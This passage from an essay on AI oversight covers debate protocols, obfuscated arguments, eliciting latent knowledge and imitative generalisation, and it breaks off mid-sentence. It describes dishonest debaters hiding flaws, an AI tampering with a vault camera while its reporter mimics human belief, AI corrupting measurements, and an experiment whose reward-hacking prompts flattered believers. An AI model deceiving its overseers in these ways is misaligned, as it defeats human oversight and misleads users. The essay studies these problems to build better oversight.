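Finzi and colleagues also write that if a large enough computer could have simulated the processes that generate natural data, synthetic data could have replaced all of it. This may well be right for training, since a model can learn as much about coins from a simulated toss as from a real one. But the judge wants to know how a particular coin landed, and a simulation can show that only if it starts from that coin's speed and spin.

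To forecast a chaotic system, a judge needs an extremely precise starting measurement. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, discard anything before the decimal point, and repeat. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3 and the judge measures 0.300001. After ten steps the true value is 0.2 and hers is about 0.201. After nineteen steps the true value is 0.4 and hers is about 0.924, so her forecast is useless.

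The error doubles at every step, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. Whether the number is in the upper half of the interval after $t$ steps therefore depends only on digit $t+1$ of the starting value. To forecast 1,000 steps, the judge needs 1,000 binary digits of the starting value, and for almost every starting value these are as patternless as the coin record. Although the law of motion fits on one line, a faster computer cannot supply these digits.

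She can still calculate some things without measuring anything. From almost every starting value, the number spends half its time in the upper half of the interval. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection. A limited observer can learn how often each kind of state occurs, even though she can't predict the state far ahead. Calculation can give her these long-run frequencies, but she needs observations to predict the state at a particular time.

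### What another digit costs

The oracle models of debate count a measurement as one step, however precise it is. In *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* (2009), Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker study what happens when precision takes time. They connect a Turing machine to a physical experiment, which it uses as an oracle. The machine's query sets the experiment's parameters and the required precision, and the machine has to wait for the result.

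One of their experiments measures an unknown mass $M$ by collision. The machine chooses a projectile of mass $m$ and fires it at speed $v$ at the unknown particle, which is at rest. In a perfectly elastic head-on collision, the projectile leaves with velocity

$$v'=v\,\frac{m-M}{m+M}.$$

The projectile bounces back if it is lighter than the particle and continues forward if it is heavier, so each shot shows which mass is greater. But as $m$ gets closer to $M$, the projectile moves away more slowly and takes longer to reach a detector. Halving the difference between the masses roughly doubles the wait, so finding the $n$th binary digit of the mass takes time roughly proportional to $2^n$.

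Beggs, Costa and Tucker found the same exponential growth in measurement time in the other experiments they analysed, and conjectured that it holds for every realistic physical theory. If they are right, nobody could keep halving a measurement's error without at least doubling the time at each step. The survey *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) notes that the experiments they studied are idealised, so they offer limited support for a conjecture about all of physics. Averaging in ordinary laboratories is even slower, because halving a random error takes four times as many independent readings.

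Because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of digits, a machine can learn only about 20 binary digits in a million steps and about 30 in a billion. The number of digits available to a polynomial-time machine therefore grows only as the logarithm of its running time. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), such a machine, when connected to any of a broad range of physical oracles, can solve only problems in the class BPP//log\*. Roughly, these are the problems that a coin-tossing polynomial-time machine can solve with a hint whose length grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

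If the conjecture applied to the furnace, with the first query taking one minute and each later query taking twice as long as the one before, ten queries would take about 17 hours and twenty would take about two years.

This work partly supports the reduction view, because it treats an experiment as a step and estimates the resources that step takes. But the estimate is for apparatus in contact with the object. A machine with no access to the particle gets none of these digits, however long it runs.

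### Five ways to reach a fact

These arguments suggest sorting facts by how someone could come to know them.

| How someone can reach the fact | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Derive it | The factors of a 600-digit number | Time |
| Simulate it from known laws and starting conditions | The date of a future eclipse | Measured positions and speeds, then time |
| Repeat an experiment | The melting point of an alloy | A sample and a furnace |
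| Consult a record of something that happened once | The temperature in a certain town at noon on a day in 1900 | The record, and a reason to trust it |
| Ask the only person who knows, or give up | A coin toss that one person saw and nobody wrote down | That person's honesty |

The reduction view fully holds for facts that can be derived. It also covers facts about eclipses and alloys if we count measurements as steps and give the judge the instruments, though some experiments are slow or impossible to repeat. With those conditions, the two sides mostly agree about these cases, but they still disagree about whether a theory of oversight may assume that the judge has access to the world.

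On the reduction view, a judge would have to work out the temperature in 1900 from the traces it left. Tree rings might allow an estimate of the season's weather, but the temperature at noon on one particular day has probably left too little evidence to work from. If the town's weather book burns, the fact may become unreachable, though the fact itself is the same. Similarly, a laboratory that loses both the recipe for an alloy and its only sample can no longer repeat the melting test and has to rely on its notes.

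### Three claims from 2026

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 consists almost entirely of derivable claims. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A judge can check these claims without a laboratory. She can check some without following the argument, because OpenAI also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

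The other results need readers to check them, and readers soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a sign error in one also affected two related ones, and that it revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A judge with enough time could find every such error from the manuscripts and the mathematics they rely on, as the reduction view predicts.

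A Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Here too, comparing the two texts only takes work.

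OpenAI made access, rather than work, the obstacle to checking another result. It announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. But it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. If the theorem is true, it can be derived like any other, so outsiders could still look for their own proof, but finding one might be far harder than checking OpenAI's.

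Derivation alone can't settle Anthropic's enzyme claim. On 23 September the company said its model Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, looking for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

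Anyone with the same sequences can check whether the pattern is there, although somebody had to collect the samples they came from. But Anthropic's researchers have not determined what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Somebody might be able to predict the function from the sequence, but researchers usually find out by testing the enzyme and its RNA together in a laboratory. Other laboratories can then repeat the test.

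The dispute over who found the system first depends on records. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied these enzymes for four years and had made the central discovery more than a year earlier, but had not published it. He also said the team had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and drafts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

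Dated notebooks and drafts in Copenhagen could show what Mestre's team knew and when. An outsider would find it harder to establish whether the team's findings reached the model. Someone could train a new model on data that definitely excluded the team's conversations and have it repeat the search. If it found the same system, we would know that Claude could have made the discovery without Mestre's help. To find out whether Claude did make it without that help, the judge would need Anthropic's records of what went into the training data.

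## Third position: some knowledge is learned from data and has no argument behind it

Suppose a laboratory measures the melting points of 100,000 alloys, publishes them all, and trains a neural network on most of them. When tested on the rest, the network is nearly always right to within ten degrees. Someone then enters the recipe for a new alloy, and the network predicts a melting point of 1,412 °C. If the judge asks why the alloy should melt at that temperature, there may be no answer except that the network predicted it.

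In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people and machines know things in broadly two ways, either by reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, or by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything a model knows, and they thought it plausible that much of this knowledge is supported by a long argument in which a person could follow every step. For decisions that no manageable argument can justify, one of their suggestions was to find grounds for trusting what the model has learned from data, without debating each answer.

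This differs from both earlier positions. The judge in the alloy example has access to all the observations, since the laboratory published them. She could also repeat the training, since it was a computation, but that would help her no more than a list of the network's multiplications. She would still have no argument from the recipe to the temperature.

A defender of the reduction view can answer that the test results are the argument. If the network was right about 990 of 1,000 alloys that were not in its training data, the judge has good reason to trust it on the next alloy of the same sort. I think this is correct, but only for similar alloys. If the new alloy contains a metal that appears in none of the 100,000 recipes, the test results provide little evidence that the network will be right about it, and the judge needs to know what the network has learned.

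Human experts are often in the network's position. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend to a layperson with an explicit argument in a reasonable time. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience with it. A commenter on the post gave the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean.

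Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists "inferences without succinct justification" as a difficulty for debate and similar methods. An AI system might act on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language.

Ren, Guo and colleagues tested something close to this in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026). They gave language models a synthetic dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, and asked which recipe would work best. To find the right answers, they ran every recipe with ten different random seeds. Guessing would score 33%. The leading models scored about 76% on 500 questions, and the best of ten human researchers scored 66% on a set of 50.

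Longer reasoning barely helped. Ren and colleagues asked models the same 50 questions at settings from no reasoning to the maximum. One model improved slightly with its first few hundred words of reasoning, but otherwise accuracy stayed within the noise and the answers rarely changed. Because a test with 50 questions could miss a difference of up to about seven percentage points, the result is fairly good evidence that reasoning adds little but only weak evidence that it adds nothing.

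Anyone could derive every answer in this experiment by running the code included in the questions, but the models mostly seem to have reached their answers another way. So a fact can belong in the "derive it" row of the earlier table even though the AI knows it only by habit. The judge can then ignore the AI's reasons and derive the fact herself.

The experiment also shows how high average accuracy can mislead the judge. Ren and colleagues built pairs of questions that compared the same recipes on different datasets. The models were right 81–95% of the time when the same recipe won on both datasets, but 46–50% of the time when the winner changed.

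### Translation without a bilingual speaker

Christiano's *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) describes a case in which nobody can do the derivation. A language model has read a great deal of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so it presumably has some idea of how to translate Klingon into English. But a person who knows no Klingon can't tell a good translation from a bad one, so they can't reward the model for good ones.

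Suppose an honest debater says "qapla" means "great success" and a dishonest one says it means "minor success". They can quote passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence. Suppose each one favours "great success" by a factor of 1.01. Starting from even odds, the honest debater needs about 700 independent passages to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. A judge who consistently underrates each passage by one per cent will still be near even odds after reading them all.

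The judge also needs to know what the other words in each passage mean, and the debaters may disagree about those too. The honest debater also may not be able to find the right passages. Christiano points out that someone who can translate between Spanish and English does not remember all the documents from which they learned a particular word.

On the reduction view, 700 passages is not an especially long argument, and a computer could search the texts for them. A harder problem for this view is that the readings depend on each other. The evidence for "great success" is that a whole interpretation of Klingon that includes this reading fits the texts better than the alternatives do, and debate can't easily break that comparison into smaller disputes.

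Christiano expects the same difficulty wherever an AI system learns things that no person knows. Hiring better-informed judges works only while somebody has the knowledge. If an AI reports an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, a user who ignores the intuition may lose out to competitors, and a user who follows it can judge the AI only by the results. Christiano thinks this is dangerous because people can't measure everything they care about, and an AI judged by measurements has an incentive to corrupt those measurements.

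### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether AI could teach people enough to keep up with it. In their example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

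To predict the video correctly, the network must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to add a "reporter" to the network and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two very different reporters give the same answers. A "direct translator" puts what the network has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

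The report uses a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a case where it would fail. One of the builder's proposals is to "have AI help humans improve our understanding". AI assistants would help people do science in a broad sense, which includes reading, arguing, forming hypotheses and running experiments. People could then recognise kinds of tampering they would otherwise have missed, and train the reporter on them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate or a similar method can make the assistants honest. The proposal is close to the reduction view because more science would supply the judge's missing knowledge.

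The breaker's counterexample is titled "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights in many small steps that each reduce its error.

Christiano and colleagues are more cautious in the text than in the heading. They see no particular reason why gradient descent and science should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge, and they allow that either could need less for a given kind of knowledge. They conclude only that an assistant able to teach people everything the vault's AI knows could plausibly take much more computation to train than the vault's AI did. To illustrate, they compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation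 to train.

A defender of the reduction view can say this just takes more resources, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguards. On the other hand, their report looks for methods that work in the worst case, so the breaker wins by describing any coherent case in which the method fails, however unlikely. The AlphaFold comparison is a thought experiment about resource requirements that nobody had measured.

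### Overseeing the learning itself

The most direct reply is to treat learning as a search and let the judge decide what to search for. Christiano called this idea "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Let $D$ be a set of examples, each with a question $x$ and a known answer $y$, and let $z$ be a set of background notes that a person could read. The search looks for the notes

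$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is the person's prior, the probability she gives the notes before she sees any data. $P_H(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability she gives to answer $y$ if she assumes the notes are true. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so by Bayes' theorem $z^*$ is the notes she would find most probable after studying all the data.

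She doesn't have time to study it all, so machine learning does most of the work:

1. People rate the plausibility of some candidate notes, and judge how likely particular answers are if the notes are true.
2. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
3. A search uses the models to find notes with a high score, and people supply fresh judgements as it moves on to new candidates.
4. People use the winning notes to answer a sample of the new questions, and another model learns to imitate those answers.

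The models only imitate people on the kinds of question they learned from. Extending what was learned from that data to different kinds of question depends on human judgement about which notes are sensible.

In Barnes's example, the people labelling photographs of dogs by breed have never learned what a husky looks like. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. Note A reads "a husky is large and fluffy and looks like a wolf", and note B reads "if the lower half of the photograph is mostly white, it shows a husky".

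The following numbers are invented. Before seeing any photographs, the person gives note A a probability of 0.01 and note B a probability of 0.0001, since breeds don't usually depend on the ground. There are 100 labelled photographs. Using note A, she gives each correct label a probability of 0.90. Using note B, she gives it 0.92, because white ground is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

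| Note | Prior | Fit to 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| B: white ground | −9.2 | −8.3 | −17.5 |

Note B fits the data better, so a method based only on fit would choose it and then mislabel the huskies on grass. Including the prior puts note A ahead by 2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1.

However, the prior gives note A only a fixed advantage. Note B reduces it by about 0.022 with every photograph, so it would overtake note A after about 210 photographs. Barnes supposes that the two notes fit the labelled data equally well, in which case the prior decides between them however many photographs there are. When the bad note fits slightly better, a large dataset with no huskies off the snow leads to the mistake that the method was supposed to prevent.

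One labelled photograph of a husky on grass would help a lot to prevent it. If the person gives that label a probability of 0.90 using note A and 0.01 using note B, note A gains 4.5 over note B, which offsets about 200 photographs of huskies on snow. Here one well-chosen observation would help the judge more than a better argument.

For Klingon, the notes would come from a helper model that explains what phrases mean. A person would use the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text, and training would reward the helper when she guessed well. She could then use the same helper to judge translations into English. An explanation of "qapla" would be justified by improving predictions across all the texts, so nobody would have to argue for it.

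### Notes that nobody can read

Real notes would be much longer than one sentence, and Barnes expects them to contain so much information that a person might take impractically long to use them. She hopes that debate or amplification could help. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants to answer. In debate, two debaters could, for example, argue about what a library of notes implies for one photograph and quote only the relevant lines.

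This is less circular than it looks, because once the notes are fixed, working out what they imply is step-by-step reasoning, which debate was designed to check. But the proposal then also has debate's weaknesses, including obfuscated arguments. Mistakes by the judge could also spoil the search. Lechner and colleagues, who study learning through debate in a different formal setting, found that slightly unreliable feedback from the verifier can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

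Some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written notes, which would have to explain how to find the edge of an ear by doing arithmetic on pixels. People are at least good at vision, but she finds it much less clear how anyone would write usable instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

Barnes's alternative is to make the notes a neural network with labels on its parts. The blind person could then read off that the "floppy ears" detector is active without knowing how it works. However, the label "husky detector" could end up on a part that detects snow, which would do just as well on the labelled photographs. Barnes hopes the person would judge this label unlikely under their prior, since they could tell that the detector responds to white ground and ignores ears and tails. But nobody knows what labels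 would let a person understand a large network well enough to make such judgements.

The Klingon helper has a similar problem. A reader of Christiano's post asked what would stop the helper from announcing that the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", or from inventing a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either would lead the person to the right guess. Christiano thought a crude prior, roughly that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean, might be enough for translation. For the general problem, he had no credible way to represent a prior over complicated programs, and he called the proposal a "vague hope".

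*Eliciting latent knowledge* raises a further objection that applies even if the search works perfectly. The notes that best predict the vault's video might describe the world in entirely unfamiliar terms, without mentioning diamonds or robbers. A person could use them to predict every frame accurately without learning whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains us. People might work out which parts of the code correspond to ordinary objects much faster than they could have discovered the code, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure for recognising it, and without one the original problem of choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator remains.

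### Experiments in 2026

Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, ran an experiment that resembles imitative generalisation. They kept a model's weights fixed and had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions given to it, looking for instructions that earned more reward. Anything learned this way has to appear in the text of the instructions, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to earn more reward and leaves whatever the model learns there.

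The experiments used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated user asked about a dubious idea, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted the AI's advice in the past. The resulting instructions included an explicit policy of checking the user's history, then debunking the idea for sceptics and confirming it for believers. Across the three tasks, instructions that produced frequent cheating usually described it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to cheat at similar rates mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning.

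Deleting the instructions that encouraged cheating reduced it, although in a few cases leftover phrases still encouraged some. But in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the rewriting model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, though they expect better methods to narrow the gap.

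This experiment tests whether readable text can hold what a model learns. It doesn't test the human prior, because the search rewarded only performance and because a language model did the task instead of a person. A commenter noted the similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no other experiments on it.

Ren and colleagues also produced something like Barnes's notes. Over eight rounds of 50 new questions, Claude Opus 5 predicted which training recipe would win and named the general rules it relied on. Each rule gained or lost credit depending on whether the prediction was right, and another model merged duplicates and narrowed rules that were too broad. Given 20 of these rules, the weaker model GPT-4o did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 did without them.

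So a person could read much of this knowledge in a couple of minutes, even though longer reasoning had hardly improved the models' answers. A rule on the list needs no derivation, because its record of correct predictions supports it. But readable rules may be less accurate. A decision tree simple enough for a person to follow scored 61.8% on the benchmark, while a regression that combined 87 measurements scored 74.2%.

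Other researchers try to read the knowledge directly from the network. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true. They train some probes on easy questions with known answers, hoping the probes will also work on hard ones. They train others without answers, by searching for a logically consistent pattern, such as one that always labels one of a statement and its negation true and the other false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that many features other than truth meet this requirement, and probes tend to pick out whichever feature is most prominent.

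In 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog tested methods based on both ideas, separately and together. They took solutions to school mathematics problems and added features unrelated to correctness, such as flattery or differences in punctuation or tense. The probes became less accurate when the added feature was prominent enough. Combining several probes helped only sometimes.

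## First point of dispute: is the derivation short enough to check?

A judge who cannot rely on what a network has learned needs an argument she can check. On the reduction view, such an argument always exists, though it may be very long. Brown-Cohen and Irving's model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a way to count its steps. In a debate, the judge can skip checking nearly all of them if one debater can always point to the flawed step, but often neither debater can.

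### Two oracles and an exchange rate

The human oracle in this model can answer "I don't know", and the debaters have their own oracle, which can answer more questions. The two oracles agree whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no". The function $f$ gives the number of steps needed to reproduce the debater oracle's answers in a form humans can judge, with $f(n)$ steps for a question of length $n$.

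A language model may have learned a quick shortcut from its training data, while a derivation that a person could check might need about as many steps as there are items in the whole dataset. Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage will usually come from such shortcuts. The reduction view relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, but they use the same thesis to argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, because it is only a computer. If AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. In that case, it never performed the long derivation that the judge would need.

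Suppose Alice's argument has a million steps, and spelling out each one would take a million steps that a human can judge. The full version has $10^{12}$ steps. In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has to write out all of them, which is infeasible, even though the judge only has to check the one step that Bob then points to.

Alice can write far less by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. She writes the million-step version, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. She expands that step into a million steps that a human can judge, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice has then written about two million steps instead of $10^{12}$. More levels reduce the total further. If the same $10^{12}$ steps come from six levels of 100 steps each, a debate that follows one path needs only 600 steps.

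### A flaw that nobody can find

The saving depends on Bob pointing to the faulty step. But the debater oracle can reply "I don't know", and Alice can write "yes" or "no" in her argument when she doesn't know the answer. If one of her million answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to ask her to expand all of them, and the total is $10^{12}$ again.

Factoring shows how easily Alice can arrange this. Let $N$ be the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each.

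1. Alice claims that $N$ is prime. Both debaters know that this is false, because a standard test quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors.
2. If $N$ is composite, it has a prime factor no larger than $\sqrt N$. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt N$ into a million intervals, which she chooses so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any of them.
3. She claims that there is no factor in the first interval, none in the second, and so on. If all million claims were true, $N$ would be prime, so exactly one of them is false.
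4. Bob has to say which. If he could do this reliably, he could make Alice divide that interval into a million smaller ones and repeat the process, and after about fifty rounds he would have the factor. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time.
5. If Bob guesses, he has a one in a million chance of choosing the false claim in the first round alone. Otherwise the debate continues on a true claim, which Alice can defend honestly.

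Barnes and Christiano, who reported the problem in 2020, point out that the honest side may look no better to a judge than the dishonest side. Suppose the honest debater proves that $N$ is composite by running the test and then proving that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain an error, although he can't say where. Each debater is now defending a long argument, and each claims that the other's argument has a flaw they can't locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

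They don't think this particular example would defeat a real debate. The judge might well accept that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring, so that a failure to find an error counts in favour of the honest proof and says little about the other one. But the trick does not require cryptography. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice can pick any statement $X$ that seems equally likely to be true or false, and assert both

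$$X \quad\text{and}\quad X\Rightarrow F.$$

Together they imply $F$, and exactly one of them is false. If $X$ is true, the false one is $X\Rightarrow F$; otherwise it is $X$. She can then split $X$ by picking another such statement $Y$ and asserting $Y\Rightarrow X$ and $(Y\Rightarrow X)\Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether $Y$ is true. She can split $X\Rightarrow F$ the same way. Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and someone who can't settle the statements Alice picked has no reason to suspect any one claim more than the others.

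### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while running debates between people about physics questions. They wanted judges who could reason but didn't know the physics, so they accepted people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz. The debaters followed a fixed format in which they broke each claim into smaller ones.

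As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Their examples concerned icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each case, someone looking at the early branches couldn't tell which half of the argument contained the mistake, and no way of finding it seemed easier than reading every node.

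The honest arguments were also long. Two of the trees Barnes and Christiano drew up had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, where the judge had to decide, the debaters' probabilities differed very little. The widest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

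Small doubts matter because they compound. If an argument depends on sixty independent claims, each 96% likely to be true, the whole argument is only about 9% likely to be sound. At 99% each, the figure is about 55%. A dishonest debater can therefore make a sound argument look doubtful by adding a few per cent of doubt to every step.

The evidence comes from one team and one subject. A commenter asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and was told that it had not done so systematically. Still, the evidence shows that people can use the strategy in ordinary language against opponents who know the subject.

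Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which need a witness short enough to check in full. Earlier results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, the 2018 theorem covered PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano extended it to NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs, by letting each debater question a saved copy of the other.

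If the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it, which removes much of the reason for having a debate. Barnes and Christiano made an exception for robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many flaws, because random checks would find one. They believed that many important decisions have no argument small enough or robust enough.

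### Questions with a planted answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen to get a new number $N'$, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether $N'$ has a factor in a certain interval. This is a trapdoor question, because Bob knows the answer from choosing the primes and can prove it, although he could not have computed it from $N'$ alone. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, Bob can continue the debate on that question and win.

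The method works only if Bob can make such questions and Alice cannot tell them from the ones that arise naturally in the debate.

The first requirement fails for some problems. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and in practice the only way to find an input that gives a chosen output is trial and error. Suppose the problem is to find, for a given random string $x$, a string $w$ such that the hash of $x$ and $w$ together is all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would have to find an $x$ and $w$ that hash to all zeros himself, which is just as hard as the original problem.

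Specifying a target $y$ for the hash in the question fixes this. Bob can then choose $x$ and $w$ at random, compute the hash and use the result as $y$. He knows the answer, and nobody who sees only $x$ and $y$ can feasibly tell that he planted it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a general condition that would always give Bob this freedom. One candidate was to assume that questions come up about as often as their reversed versions. Bob could then choose a checking program and a proposed solution at random, and reverse the program's verdict whenever it rejected the solution. But the debaters would then have to solve problems that are too hard for them. For example, "Is there a route of at most $k$ steps that never visits the same place twice?" is easy to answer. If Bob reverses the check, the question becomes whether there is such a route of more than $k$ steps, which is NP-hard.

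A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that even where trapdoors exist, a dishonest Alice could answer "I don't know" to every question. Under the proposed rules, Bob would then have to return to her original argument and choose a step. Irving replied that repeated ignorance would count against Alice only if someone could show that the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones. He and his colleagues didn't know how to formalise this, but they had another protocol forthcoming.

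### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented that protocol, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the next round she breaks that subclaim down further, and at the end the judge rules on a single small claim.

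Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% probability in the last round and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.9 points if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. In earlier rounds, Bob's probabilities for the next set of subclaims replace the judge's ruling, so Alice gains if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted.

An obfuscated argument now earns Alice very little, because to collect a reward she has to know where Bob is wrong, and she doesn't. If she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After a second round the error falls to 0.01, and after six rounds it is about one in a million.

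The rule creates a danger for honest provers, because Bob can spread vague doubt over true subclaims as well. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, require an honest argument to be stable. Let $z_i$ be the correct answer to subclaim $i$ and $z_i'$ a possibly mistaken one. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$,

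$$\Pr[z_i'\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Their example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. Bob can therefore make the conclusion certain to fail by doubting each favourable study by 25% in the most damaging way, so $\rho=4$. In a proof with $q$ steps that must all be right, a doubt of $1/q$ about each step can do the same, so $\rho=q$.

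The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found and corrected the error.

The corrected theorem covers a debate of $d$ rounds.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can earn an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, whatever Bob does. (The theorem allows for a small fraction of questions where these conditions fail.)
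- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to at most $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a margin of error chosen in advance.

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. One who is right on 80% of questions earns at most about 0.0031 plus the margin, so training favours honesty if the margin is below about 0.0008. Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she tends to lose, which is a safe mistake but makes the method less useful.

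A smaller margin requires a more powerful Bob. The theorem gives him a circuit whose size is at most of order

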